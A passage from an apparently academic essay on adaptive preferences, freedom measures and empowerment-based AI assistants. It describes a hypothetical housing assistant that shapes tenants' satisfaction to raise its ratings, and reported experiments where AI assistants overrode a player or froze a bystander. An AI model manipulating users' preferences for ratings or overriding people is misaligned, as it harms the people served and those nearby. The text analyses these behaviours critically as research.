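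Elsewhere Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. He doubts that the widows were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the similar example of malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who didn't see themselves that way until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with.

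Sen instead judges people's lives by their capabilities, and *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 1999) treats poverty itself as a lack of basic capabilities. Nussbaum goes further and lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. By either standard, the tenant has lost two real opportunities. The approach also distinguishes the tenant from someone who chooses a narrow life when other lives are open to them, just as it distinguishes a person who is starving from one who is fasting.

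But capability theorists can't call the tenant worse off overall without deciding how much contentment makes up for a lost career. Under Sen's least controversial rule for comparing two lives, one is better if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. This rule doesn't rank the two lives here, because the tenant has more happiness but fewer opportunities. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, avoids part of the problem by setting critical thresholds, below which gains in one area can't compensate for losses in another. Ruan also defines value by what a system adds to people's lasting capabilities, on the grounds that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow.

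We can criticise the assistant without setting an exchange rate between happiness and opportunity. The city could have repaired the wall and offered a maths class, and the tenant could have been content with that. That life would have had at least as much happiness and more opportunity, so Sen's rule ranks it above the tenant's actual life. This criticism fails only where nothing better was feasible, as with an incurable injury.

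An optimiser built on capabilities would open options whether or not people wanted them, and its typical fault would be making those options hard to give up. For example, the tenant who has chosen good neighbours and a choir might get monthly reminders about the transfer list for the rest of their life. Nussbaum would object to a system that forced people to use their opportunities, because she thinks governments should guarantee adults capabilities and let them decide whether to use them.

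### When to believe contented people

All these criticisms of the assistant depend on someone judging that a person's contentment isn't enough to show that their life is going well. People have often made that judgement badly.

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often explain this away as adaptation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends this testimony and argues that the explanation assumes what it needs to prove, because it works only for someone who already knows that disability makes life worse. By the same reasoning, a person who thought it was bad to be gay could dismiss what every contented gay person says about their life. The evidence on adaptation to disability is mixed, and it can't show whose judgement is mistaken.

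Feminist philosophers have had a related dispute about women who appear to accept abuse. According to *Adaptive Preferences*, an empirical study of how ordinary people see such cases, some theories treat these women as irrational or lacking autonomy, while others hold that acceptance can be a sound response to the alternatives. Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who eats last may care about her health and know what she would risk by demanding more. Khader still considers an adaptive preference harmful if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. She wants outsiders to find this out by talking to people rather than diagnosing them from afar.

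Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers reject as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A person who can't become a concert pianist and comes to prefer teaching hasn't made a mistake. Bruckner judges a preference by the person's own appraisal of it, which seems right for the would-be pianist. But the tenant's preference might also pass this test, because the assistant has had five years to influence how the tenant appraises things.

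We can accept all of this without trusting the assistant. A jury can discount the testimony of a witness coached by a lawyer without thinking that the witness is stupid or dishonest. Similarly, we can take disabled people's word about their own lives and still give less weight to a rating when the company that profits from it has spent years shaping the answer. The way the contentment came about justifies the doubt, and a narrow life alone would not.

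Stoics and Buddhists offer a stronger challenge, because they try to reduce their desires and regard success as wisdom. Elster doesn't object to them. As Holton explains, people who want their desires to fit the world, and work to make them fit, are rationally planning their own character. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, a blind drive changes the fox's desires without his knowledge. Elster opens the chapter *Sour grapes* with La Fontaine's version, in which La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. He then quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thinks the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

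The tenant fits neither description. There was a plan of sorts, but it was in the assistant's training and served the firm's ratings. An assistant that taught a tenant Stoic exercises on request, and also reported the damp, would be much less open to criticism.

If the city switches the assistant to a more demanding style because it thinks tenants ought to want more, it is still open to the charge of paternalism, because it overrides their stated wishes for their own good. That charge would be decisive if the city had left tenants alone until now. But the assistant has been influencing them for five years, and the city can end that influence without telling them how to live. It can stop rewarding contentment, have the assistant routinely mention repairs and deadlines, and accept it if tenants still say they are happy. Forcing someone to move out of a damp flat they like would be paternalistic.

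Two papers on AI draw on these debates to argue against preferences as the sole target. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel notes that people can prefer things that harm them or others, and looks for principles that people with different moral views could fairly agree on. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an assistant should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. One such standard might require a housing assistant to tell every tenant what the landlord owes them, even when this lowers the rating and whether or not the tenant can prove that their life is going badly.

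### Berlin's slave and Pettit's master

Someone who thinks the tenant's life is going perfectly well might still think the tenant is less free. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin came to this view after first describing freedom, in his influential 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He later saw that, on this definition, a slave could become free by ceasing to want whatever his master forbade, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Berlin accepted that this might make people happier or safer, but denied that it would make them freer. He concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open, including doors a person has no wish to go through.

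The Stoic Epictetus, who had been a slave, thought someone who mastered his desires was free. Berlin compared gaining freedom this way to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off.

Berlin argued that people can't make themselves free by adapting their wishes to what a master allows. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), the republican philosopher Philip Pettit argues that they can't do it by charming the master into allowing more either. In the first case their freedom would depend on what they happened to want, and in the second on what the master happened to want. Pettit contrasts Berlin's view with that of Thomas Hobbes, for whom people are free if nothing stops them doing what they want to do. On Hobbes's view, a tenant who wants to stay is free even if the firm that controls moving wouldn't let them leave.

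| Situation | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant wants to move and the firm forbids it | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| The tenant learns to prefer staying | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| The tenant charms the firm into allowing a move | Free | Free | Unfree |
| A rule that the firm can't change allows a move | Free | Free | Free |

Pettit thinks Berlin's position is unstable, because anyone who rejects Hobbes's view because of the second row should reject Berlin's because of the third. A person who depends on another's goodwill has a lower standing than the other, even if the goodwill is never withdrawn, and republicans consider that a wrong in itself.

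The argument about adapted wishes applies to a benevolent system as well as a cruel one. Tenants still can't move if the firm closes the transfer list and the assistant kindly helps them accept it.

The argument about charm is easier to resist, because a tenant who charms the firm becomes able to move, while one who adapts still can't. A follower of Berlin can therefore say that charm makes the tenant free to move, though not securely. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who both defend a version of Berlin's view, add that people who have to flatter someone to keep an option lose other options. The tenant can move or be rude to the firm, but not both. This explains what is wrong with flattery without treating unchecked power as a loss of freedom in itself.

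Suppose a benevolent assistant controls the transfer list, demands no flattery and would never close an option, whatever tenants said or did. By Carter and Kramer's reasoning, tenants lose nothing. Pettit would object that the assistant could still interfere if it chose to. But if nobody could ever alter its behaviour, it's unclear whether it has a choice in the sense his objection requires. It would work more like the unchangeable rule in the table's last row, so his objection doesn't clearly apply.

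No existing assistant is like that. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT treated its users in April 2025 and began changing it back within days. Users could complain, but they had no power to decide. An assistant treats users well only as long as its owner wants it to, so Pettit's argument applies to the firm even if it doesn't apply to the software. Pettit's test probably can't be all-or-nothing. Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, everybody is always unfree, because enough of their neighbours could gang up on them. It seems better to ask how hard it would be for the firm to close the transfer list, and whether tenants could stop it.

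Neither Berlin nor Pettit helps much with a tenant who has lost the wish to move while the list stays open under a rule that binds the firm, because every option is open and no one can close it. The problem concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* calls the positive sense of freedom, in which people control their own lives and choose the right options for the right reasons. Berlin distrusted that idea as a political goal because rulers who claim to know what people would want if they were truly themselves have often used it to justify coercion. His warning applies as much to a city that tries to restore its tenants' ambitions as to a firm that wears them down.

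## Ways to measure how free people are

If freedom depends on which options are open to a person, as Berlin thought, the simplest way to measure it is to count those options. Economists have worked out which beliefs about freedom commit someone to this method, but few of them like the resulting measure.

### Why counting seems unavoidable

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked option sets by how much freedom they offer to someone who will pick one option. Write *A* ≿ *B* for "*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*", ≻ for "more freedom than" and ~ for "the same freedom as". They start from three axioms:

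- A person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is: {*x*} ~ {*y*}.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
- Adding the same new option *z* to two sets doesn't change which offers more: *A* ≿ *B* if and only if *A* ∪ {*z*} ≿ *B* ∪ {*z*}.

Suppose the ranking is also transitive, so that if *A* ranks at least as high as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* ranks at least as high as *C*. The only ranking that fits is then the number of options. Four options, *a* to *d*, are enough to see why:

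1. {*a*} ~ {*c*} by the first axiom. Adding *b* to both sides gives {*a*, *b*} ~ {*b*, *c*}.
2. {*b*} ~ {*d*} for the same reason. Adding *c* to both sides gives {*b*, *c*} ~ {*c*, *d*}.
3. So {*a*, *b*} ~ {*c*, *d*}. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of equal size tie.
4. {*a*, *b*} ≻ {*a*} by the second axiom. Adding *c* gives {*a*, *b*, *c*} ≻ {*a*, *c*}, so any three options beat any two.

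Suppose the tenant with the damp wall can move to any of a hundred identical flats in the same block but can do nothing else. A neighbour can stay put, transfer to another district or train as a nurse. The counting rule ranks the tenant as freer, with 100 options to the neighbour's 3. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule naive.

The third axiom causes this trouble. If one person's only option is a flat with a blue door and another's is a nursing course, the two count as equally free. If both are then offered a flat with a green door as well, the axiom requires that they still count as equally free, even though the new flat adds almost nothing to the first person's choice and a good deal to the second's.

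Amartya Sen objected to the other two axioms. In a passage quoted in *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004), he finds it absurd to call someone who may only walk home and someone who may only hop home on one leg equally free. Permission to hop also adds little for someone who can already walk. Potoms and Lauwers recall a starker case, in which a person with twelve good options gains the option of being beheaded at dawn. Pattanaik and Xu later accepted that this wouldn't normally make anyone freer.

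### Options that differ and options worth having

One fix is to count kinds of options rather than individual options. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes a rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. Someone decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another. The number of groups measures freedom, so the hundred identical flats count as one. But the result depends on who judges similarity, because a ground-floor flat and a third-floor flat are much alike to most tenants but very different to one who uses a wheelchair.

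Another approach, from Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, is to plot each option as a point, for example by rent and distance from work, and measure the range the points span. In one version, a new option inside the existing range adds no freedom, so a tenant who can already choose between a shed and a mansion would gain no freedom from the offer of an ordinary flat.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden tried to identify which options are worth having without relying on what the person happens to want. They count an option as significant if at least one preference that a reasonable person might have in that position would make it the single best choice in the set. Hopping home isn't significant when walking is possible, but a nursing course usually is, even for a tenant who has stopped thinking about it. This makes the idea attractive as a defence against pacification.

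It also leads to a contradiction. Jones and Sugden wanted to say that adding a significant option increases freedom, that adding an insignificant one changes nothing, and that all single options offer equal freedom. Suppose walking is significant and hopping is not. Then {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, because it adds a significant option. {hop} offers as much freedom as {walk}, because neither gives a choice. {walk} offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant. Together, these comparisons imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, so one of the three principles has to be dropped.

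The choice of which to drop matters if a system is going to maximise the result. Pattanaik and Xu studied a rule that counts the options that at least one reasonable person would like best. If a tenant can choose among three mediocre flats, and each would be some reasonable person's favourite, the score is 3. If the city adds a flat that every reasonable person would prefer to those three, the score drops to 1, so training a system on this count would reward it for hiding the good flat. Their second rule avoids this when comparing two sets by first removing any option that every reasonable person would reject in favour of something in the other set. The three mediocre flats then score 0, and the set of all four scores 1.

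Costella (2023) points out in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* that there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Using people's actual preferences instead brings back the problem of the fox and the grapes, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. In Costella's example, Bob prefers being a doctor to being a farmer, but comes to prefer farming after a new government closes the medical schools. If freedom is ranked only by whether a set of options contains Bob's favourite, the closure reduced his freedom according to his old preferences but not his new ones.

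Costella's solution is to judge an option by what it lets a person reject. Being a doctor still adds to Bob's freedom if he can compare it with farming, isn't indifferent between them, and has at least one concern, such as wanting to heal people, that doesn't count against being a doctor. This works for someone who has changed their mind but kept some of their old reasons. It could still fail if an assistant spent five years wearing down a person's every reason for becoming a nurse.

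### The chance to get what one might want

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) later dropped the requirement that people have coherent preferences. Someone may want one thing in the morning and another in the afternoon, for no good reason. Sugden's criterion is met when people can get whatever they might turn out to want and are willing to pay for, and nobody has to decide whether it is good for them. In his model, traders compete to profit from customers who don't choose rationally, and the market still satisfies the criterion, roughly because any deal a customer would accept is one that some trader gains by offering.

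The nursing course is therefore valuable to the tenant simply because they might want it one day. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden adds that opportunity comes before welfare, health and people's sense of their own agency.

Because the criterion uses no weights, it can rank few trade-offs. If the city closes the transfer list and opens a nursing course, neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other, so the criterion can't rank them. The criterion also allows persuasion, because Sugden treats people as responsible for whatever they choose at the time. An assistant that talks a tenant out of nursing removes none of the tenant's options if the course stays open.

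### Asking people what they are able to do

Health economists have mostly stopped listing people's options and use questionnaires instead. The best known are the ICECAP family. The adult version, ICECAP-A, covers five areas of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each area, people choose one of four statements. The autonomy statements range from "I am able to be completely independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent". The statements describe what people can do, whether or not they do it.

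The answers produce a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). The weights come from a survey in which British adults picked the best and worst statements in each of a series of imagined lives. Terry Flynn and colleagues (2015) found that attachment and stability each made up about 22% of the scale and the other three areas about 18% each. A tenant who felt completely secure, loved and entertained but had no independence or prospect of progress would score a little over 0.6.

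*An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses interviews with 418 people in Britain to test whether the ICECAP-A score correlates more strongly with people's sense of freedom than measures of health or happiness do. The table gives the correlations.

| Statement about freedom | ICECAP-A | Health | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
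| Life is full of opportunities | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| What happens to me is out of my control (reversed) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| I can do the things in life I want to do | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

ICECAP-A did best each time, but only its lead over happiness in the last row was statistically clear. The test also compares one set of self-reports with another, so it can't show whether people who felt free had more options.

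More troublingly, capability scores in the same survey didn't vary with local crime, barriers to housing or the quality of the local housing and environment. Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest that figures for an area may be a poor guide to any one person's circumstances. That may be right, but the result would be the same if people had got used to bad housing.

The questionnaire also has ordinary weaknesses. *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014) repeated it after two weeks and found that people's answers were moderately consistent, though somewhat less so than their answers about health. *Can capabilities be self-reported?* had people think aloud as they filled it in. They very rarely misunderstood it completely, but they were sometimes unsure what "independent" or "achieve" covered.

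Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, looked for adaptation directly, using answers from 6,845 people in five countries. Healthy people averaged 0.89 on ICECAP-A, people with arthritis 0.81 and people with depression 0.63. If ill people had lowered their standards in some areas of life but not others, their five answers should fit together differently from those of healthy people. The pattern was similar enough across the groups for their averages to be comparable. Ubels and Schlander warn that this doesn't rule adaptation out, because the method would struggle to detect a group that had shifted all its answers in the same way. An AI assistant that made a whole city more easily satisfied might cause such a shift.

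*Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units* reports an average capability score of 0.8 for palliative care patients in Austria, alongside a health score of 0.4. This gap may not mean that patients have adapted to their illness, because the two scales have different zero points and a very ill person can be well supported. An interview study that Ubels and Schlander cite found little sign of such adaptation among people near the end of life.

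### Reasons for acting

Someone can have many options and still act under pressure. *Taking psychology seriously* criticises Sugden's criterion on these lines. The criticism draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that distinguishes what people do because they endorse it from what they do because they feel pushed. The Relative Autonomy Index, which grew out of that theory, scores people's reasons for what they do.

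In a version used in development surveys, people rate from 1 to 4 how true it is that they do something for each of three reasons: to avoid trouble or gain a reward, to avoid other people's disapproval, or because they personally think it worthwhile. The index is −2 times the first rating, minus the second, plus 3 times the third, so it runs from −9 to 9. Ana Vaz and colleagues used it in Chad in 2016 and found that women acted less autonomously than men on average. The psychologists Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné argued in 2014 that combining the ratings into one score loses information because the motives differ in kind.

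The index is especially prone to error, even when people answer sincerely. Suppose the tenant at first stays in the flat mainly because they fear losing their place in the queue, and rates the three reasons 4, 2 and 1. The score is −8 − 2 + 3 = −7. Five years later, the tenant thinks staying is the right thing to do and rates the reasons 1, 1 and 4. The score rises to −2 − 1 + 12 = 9, even though the transfer list has since closed.

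The polling company Gallup uses a single question, asking people in most of the world's countries whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with "your freedom to choose what you do with your life". A country's score is the share who say they are satisfied, so anything that can raise a satisfaction score without improving people's lives can raise this one. In the 2019 *World Happiness Report*, Uzbekistan and Cambodia ranked first and second on this measure, ahead of Norway. Freedom House, an American organisation whose analysts score countries on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, rated the two top-ranked countries "not free" that year. People there may have been careful about what they told an interviewer, or have compared their lives with a harsher past. They may also have been thinking of jobs and marriage, which a government can leave people free to choose even if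 it bans opposition parties.

### Whether freedom and satisfaction rise together

In ordinary conditions, freedom and happiness usually rise together. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), Inglehart, Foa and colleagues used surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. Where people's sense of free choice grew, happiness tended to grow too. Inglehart and colleagues concluded that economic growth, democracy and tolerance had made people feel freer, which had made them happier. Paolo Verme reported in 2009 that people's sense of freedom and control predicted their life satisfaction better than income, health, employment or marriage did.

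Both findings rely on the same people answering both questions, usually a few minutes apart. Someone who is in a good mood, or who tends to pick high numbers, will report more freedom and more satisfaction, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is. Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer (2011) partly avoided this by using a society's individualism as a proxy for the autonomy it allows. Across 63 countries, individualism predicted wellbeing more consistently than wealth did. Individualism is a loose proxy, though, because individualistic countries also differ from others in many other ways.

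The link is also weaker between individuals than these headlines suggest. In the British capability survey, the correlation of 0.30 between happiness and being able to do what one wants means each accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Many people must be happy without feeling very free, or feel free without being very happy. A city that raised satisfaction and assumed freedom would follow would be relying on a modest correlation, measured when nobody was trying to raise one without the other.

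### When more options don't help

More options might even make people worse off, an effect psychologists call choice overload. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), a shop let customers taste either 24 jams or 6. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

The effect turned out to be unreliable. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) analysed 99 results and found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they want to decide with as little effort as possible.

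A tenant who must choose among forty unfamiliar flats by a deadline meets several of these conditions. The remedy is to show six good matches and keep the other thirty-four a click away, which removes no options. But few people change a default, and an assistant rewarded for ratings would learn to pick the six flats that tenants accept without complaint.

The value of an extra option also depends on who chooses. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, imagine a diner who has never tried monkfish. Adding it to the menu does no harm if the diner orders, because they can ignore it. If someone else picks the dish at random, the diner might get the monkfish, and a cautious diner may prefer a menu without it. Similarly, a tenant who lets an assistant choose a flat may reasonably want some flats off the list.

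### Who sets the weights

| Measure | What it needs to know about a person | Who sets the weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | What they could do | Nobody, but whoever writes the list decides what counts as one option | Observed |
| Kinds of option | What they could do | Whoever judges similarity | Observed |
| Reasonable preferences | What they could do, and their situation | Whoever decides what is reasonable | Observed |
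| Sugden's criterion | What they could get if they wanted it | Nobody, so many comparisons stay open | Observed |
| ICECAP-A | Five answers | A sample of the public | Self-report |
| Relative Autonomy Index | Their reasons for acting | The researchers who wrote the formula | Self-report |
| Gallup question | One answer | Each respondent, privately | Self-report |

Weights from one country can be a poor fit for another. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* scored parents in China with the British weights for ICECAP-A because no Chinese ones existed. The Chinese version had also replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", so the parents' answers about kindness were weighted by how much British people value love and friendship.

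The observed measures are harder to shift by changing people's minds, but they are expensive. Freedom House can read a country's laws, but it can't tell from them whether a particular tenant could get a transfer. A city could find out by sending test applicants to request transfers, repairs and courses, and recording how often they succeed. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed scoring a list of actions like these by dividing the number a person is free to take by the total number on the list. A tenant free to take 12 of 20 listed actions would score 0.6.

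Counting how many actions on a list are open to a person gives a result that depends heavily on who writes the list. If the firm that runs the AI assistant wrote it, the list might include choosing the colour of the front door and leave out suing the landlord. The count also doesn't show why an option is missing. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives the example of a man who can't become a footballer, either because of a physical disability or because the state bars black players. The count is the same in both cases, though the second seems a greater loss of freedom.

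## Building machines to expand human options

Before a city can count the actions open to a tenant, someone has to list them. Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by calculating how much a person's actions can change what happens next. They call this empowerment and train assistants to increase it.

### Empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. A person sends a signal by acting, and the later state of the world is what comes out at the other end. If *A* is the person's action (or a sequence of actions), *S*′ is the later state and *s* is the state they start from, their empowerment is

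𝔈(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the action by seeing the later state. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so the formula uses the mix of actions that maximizes it. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

Suppose the tenant with the damp wall has a housing app with four buttons, for a repair, a transfer, a nursing course and a complaint. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that when chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes.

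| What the buttons do | Different outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each does what it promises | 4 | 2 bits |
| Repair and complaint trigger the same automatic reply | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| All four trigger the same automatic reply | 1 | 0 bits |

Unreliability also lowers the score. If the app had only two buttons and mixed up one request in ten, the tenant's score would be 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it mixed up half of all requests, the score would be zero, because the result would no longer depend on the button.

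Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment* (2013) that the measure concerns potential influence. A tenant who never presses the transfer button has as much empowerment as one who does, so talking a tenant out of wanting a transfer doesn't change the score. But the formula ignores what the outcomes are worth. An app that could only repaint the front door in any of a hundred colours would give the tenant 6.6 bits of empowerment. Economists ran into the same problem when they counted options.

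### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used empowerment to help someone whose goal the assistant doesn't know. In its simplest test, a simulated person in a small grid heads straight for a goal, but heavy blocks are in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The empowerment version moved them to increase the number of different states the person could bring about. Another version inferred the goal from the person's movements and helped them towards it.

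The table gives results from 100 trials in which blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid. The average number of steps leaves out failed trials.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, including the real one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither of them real | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
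| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Guessing the person's goal worked best when the assistant had a short and correct list of possible goals. Otherwise the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment version was slower but never made this mistake.

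Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Each player shared the controls with a software copilot that wasn't given the site's location. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so as a substitute the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and gave the copilot a larger bonus when the craft's final positions were more widely scattered. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

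When the researchers set the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering left the player more options than landing, because a craft in the air can still come down in many places, but it also stopped the player from using any of them. A housing assistant with the same fault might keep finding reasons for the tenant not to sign a lease.

### What people's actions change in practice

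The substitute from Lunar Lander works badly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. The method trains one model to predict later states from the present state and the actions of the person and the assistant, and another to predict them without the person's action. If the first model predicts much better, the person's action made a difference, and the assistant earns a higher reward.

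In the grid with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as Du's. With more blocks, Du's method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers what the cook wants | Du's method | Random |
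|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant matched or beat both older methods in every kitchen except the first, where it came just behind the method that inferred the cook's wishes, so the older methods are not a very demanding comparison. The other cook was a program that imitated human play, and no real people took part.

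Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average level of success at whatever they want. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. Real goals are not spread evenly, because hardly anyone wants some states, such as damper walls in their home.

When effective empowerment is calculated from people's actual behaviour, someone who always does the same thing scores zero, because an observer who already knows what they will choose learns nothing about the choice from the outcome. The score would therefore fall just as far if the assistant persuaded a tenant to stop trying as if the tenant had happily settled into a routine.

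Any version of empowerment can also conflict with a goal that closes off other goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can no longer go on holiday wherever it likes. They don't want an assistant to obstruct such a decision. They also point out that changing a plus sign to a minus in the objective would produce a system that takes power away from whomever its owner chose.

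### Leaving the decisions to the person

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, and a programmer who accepts it then has to find and fix the error. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the next real decision.

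The training needs no ratings. It takes an existing program, picks a point in it, and has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows, for each possible length. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above 2^(−*η*), where *η* is a number the researchers choose. If *η* is 1, the cut-off is 0.5. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

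Predictability is linked to empowerment because a nearly certain action can't carry much information about the future. If everyone would type the same line next, nobody loses influence when the assistant types it. But an unpredictable action doesn't necessarily carry much information about the future either. The name a programmer gives a variable, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to anything.

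Ellis and colleagues tested several small models as assistants on 554 programming problems, using a larger model to simulate the programmer. The table shows results for one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, paired with a simulated programmer based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

| Assistant | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved |
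|---|---|---|
| Empower | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| No extra training | 29.7% | 17.0% |
| No extra training, at most ten tokens at a time | 53.7% | 15.6% |
| Trained to write the next twenty tokens | 16.5% | 9.7% |

The third row shows how satisfaction ratings can mislead. A firm that chose its assistant by how often programmers accept its suggestions would have picked the one that keeps its suggestions short, although that assistant solved little more than half as many problems as Empower.

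Eighteen people then tried Empower and a version of the untrained assistant limited to twenty tokens, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use Empower. It interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333, and they accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.08% compared with 6.18%). They also deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions was too small to rule out chance. Nobody tested whether they had become better or worse programmers, which would take a much longer study.

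The method might carry over to a housing assistant that drafts letters. It could fill in the address, the date and the landlord's legal duty, and stop where the tenant must decide whether to ask for a repair or a lower rent. However, the rule treats anything predictable as not worth deciding. If almost all tenants in a city have learned to write that they are happy to wait, that sentence is predictable, and the assistant would write it for them.

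### The person who isn't being helped

Each of these assistants served one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a second person to the grid, a bystander with their own goals whom the assistant was not instructed to help. They generated 400 five-by-five layouts with walls and movable boxes, and trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work towards the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

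| What the assistant could do | Increased the user's empowerment | Pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost out in several ways. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed that corner. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when the user and the bystander came close to each other.

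Goal-directed help did more damage than empowerment in the last two rows, so empowerment isn't the source of the problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment version had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Greater ability also didn't always lead to more harm.

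An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could reach their goal. Helping only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The joint objective raised it in 52% of those 106 and made no clear difference in the rest. The user also reached fewer goals than when the assistant helped only the user. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct way to set the weights.

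These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders, because the program that generated the 400 layouts was designed to start the user in tight spots. The mechanism seems realistic, though. If one tenant's assistant books every early repair appointment as soon as it appears, the neighbours wait longer, and that tenant's rating doesn't reflect their wait.

### Counting attainable goals

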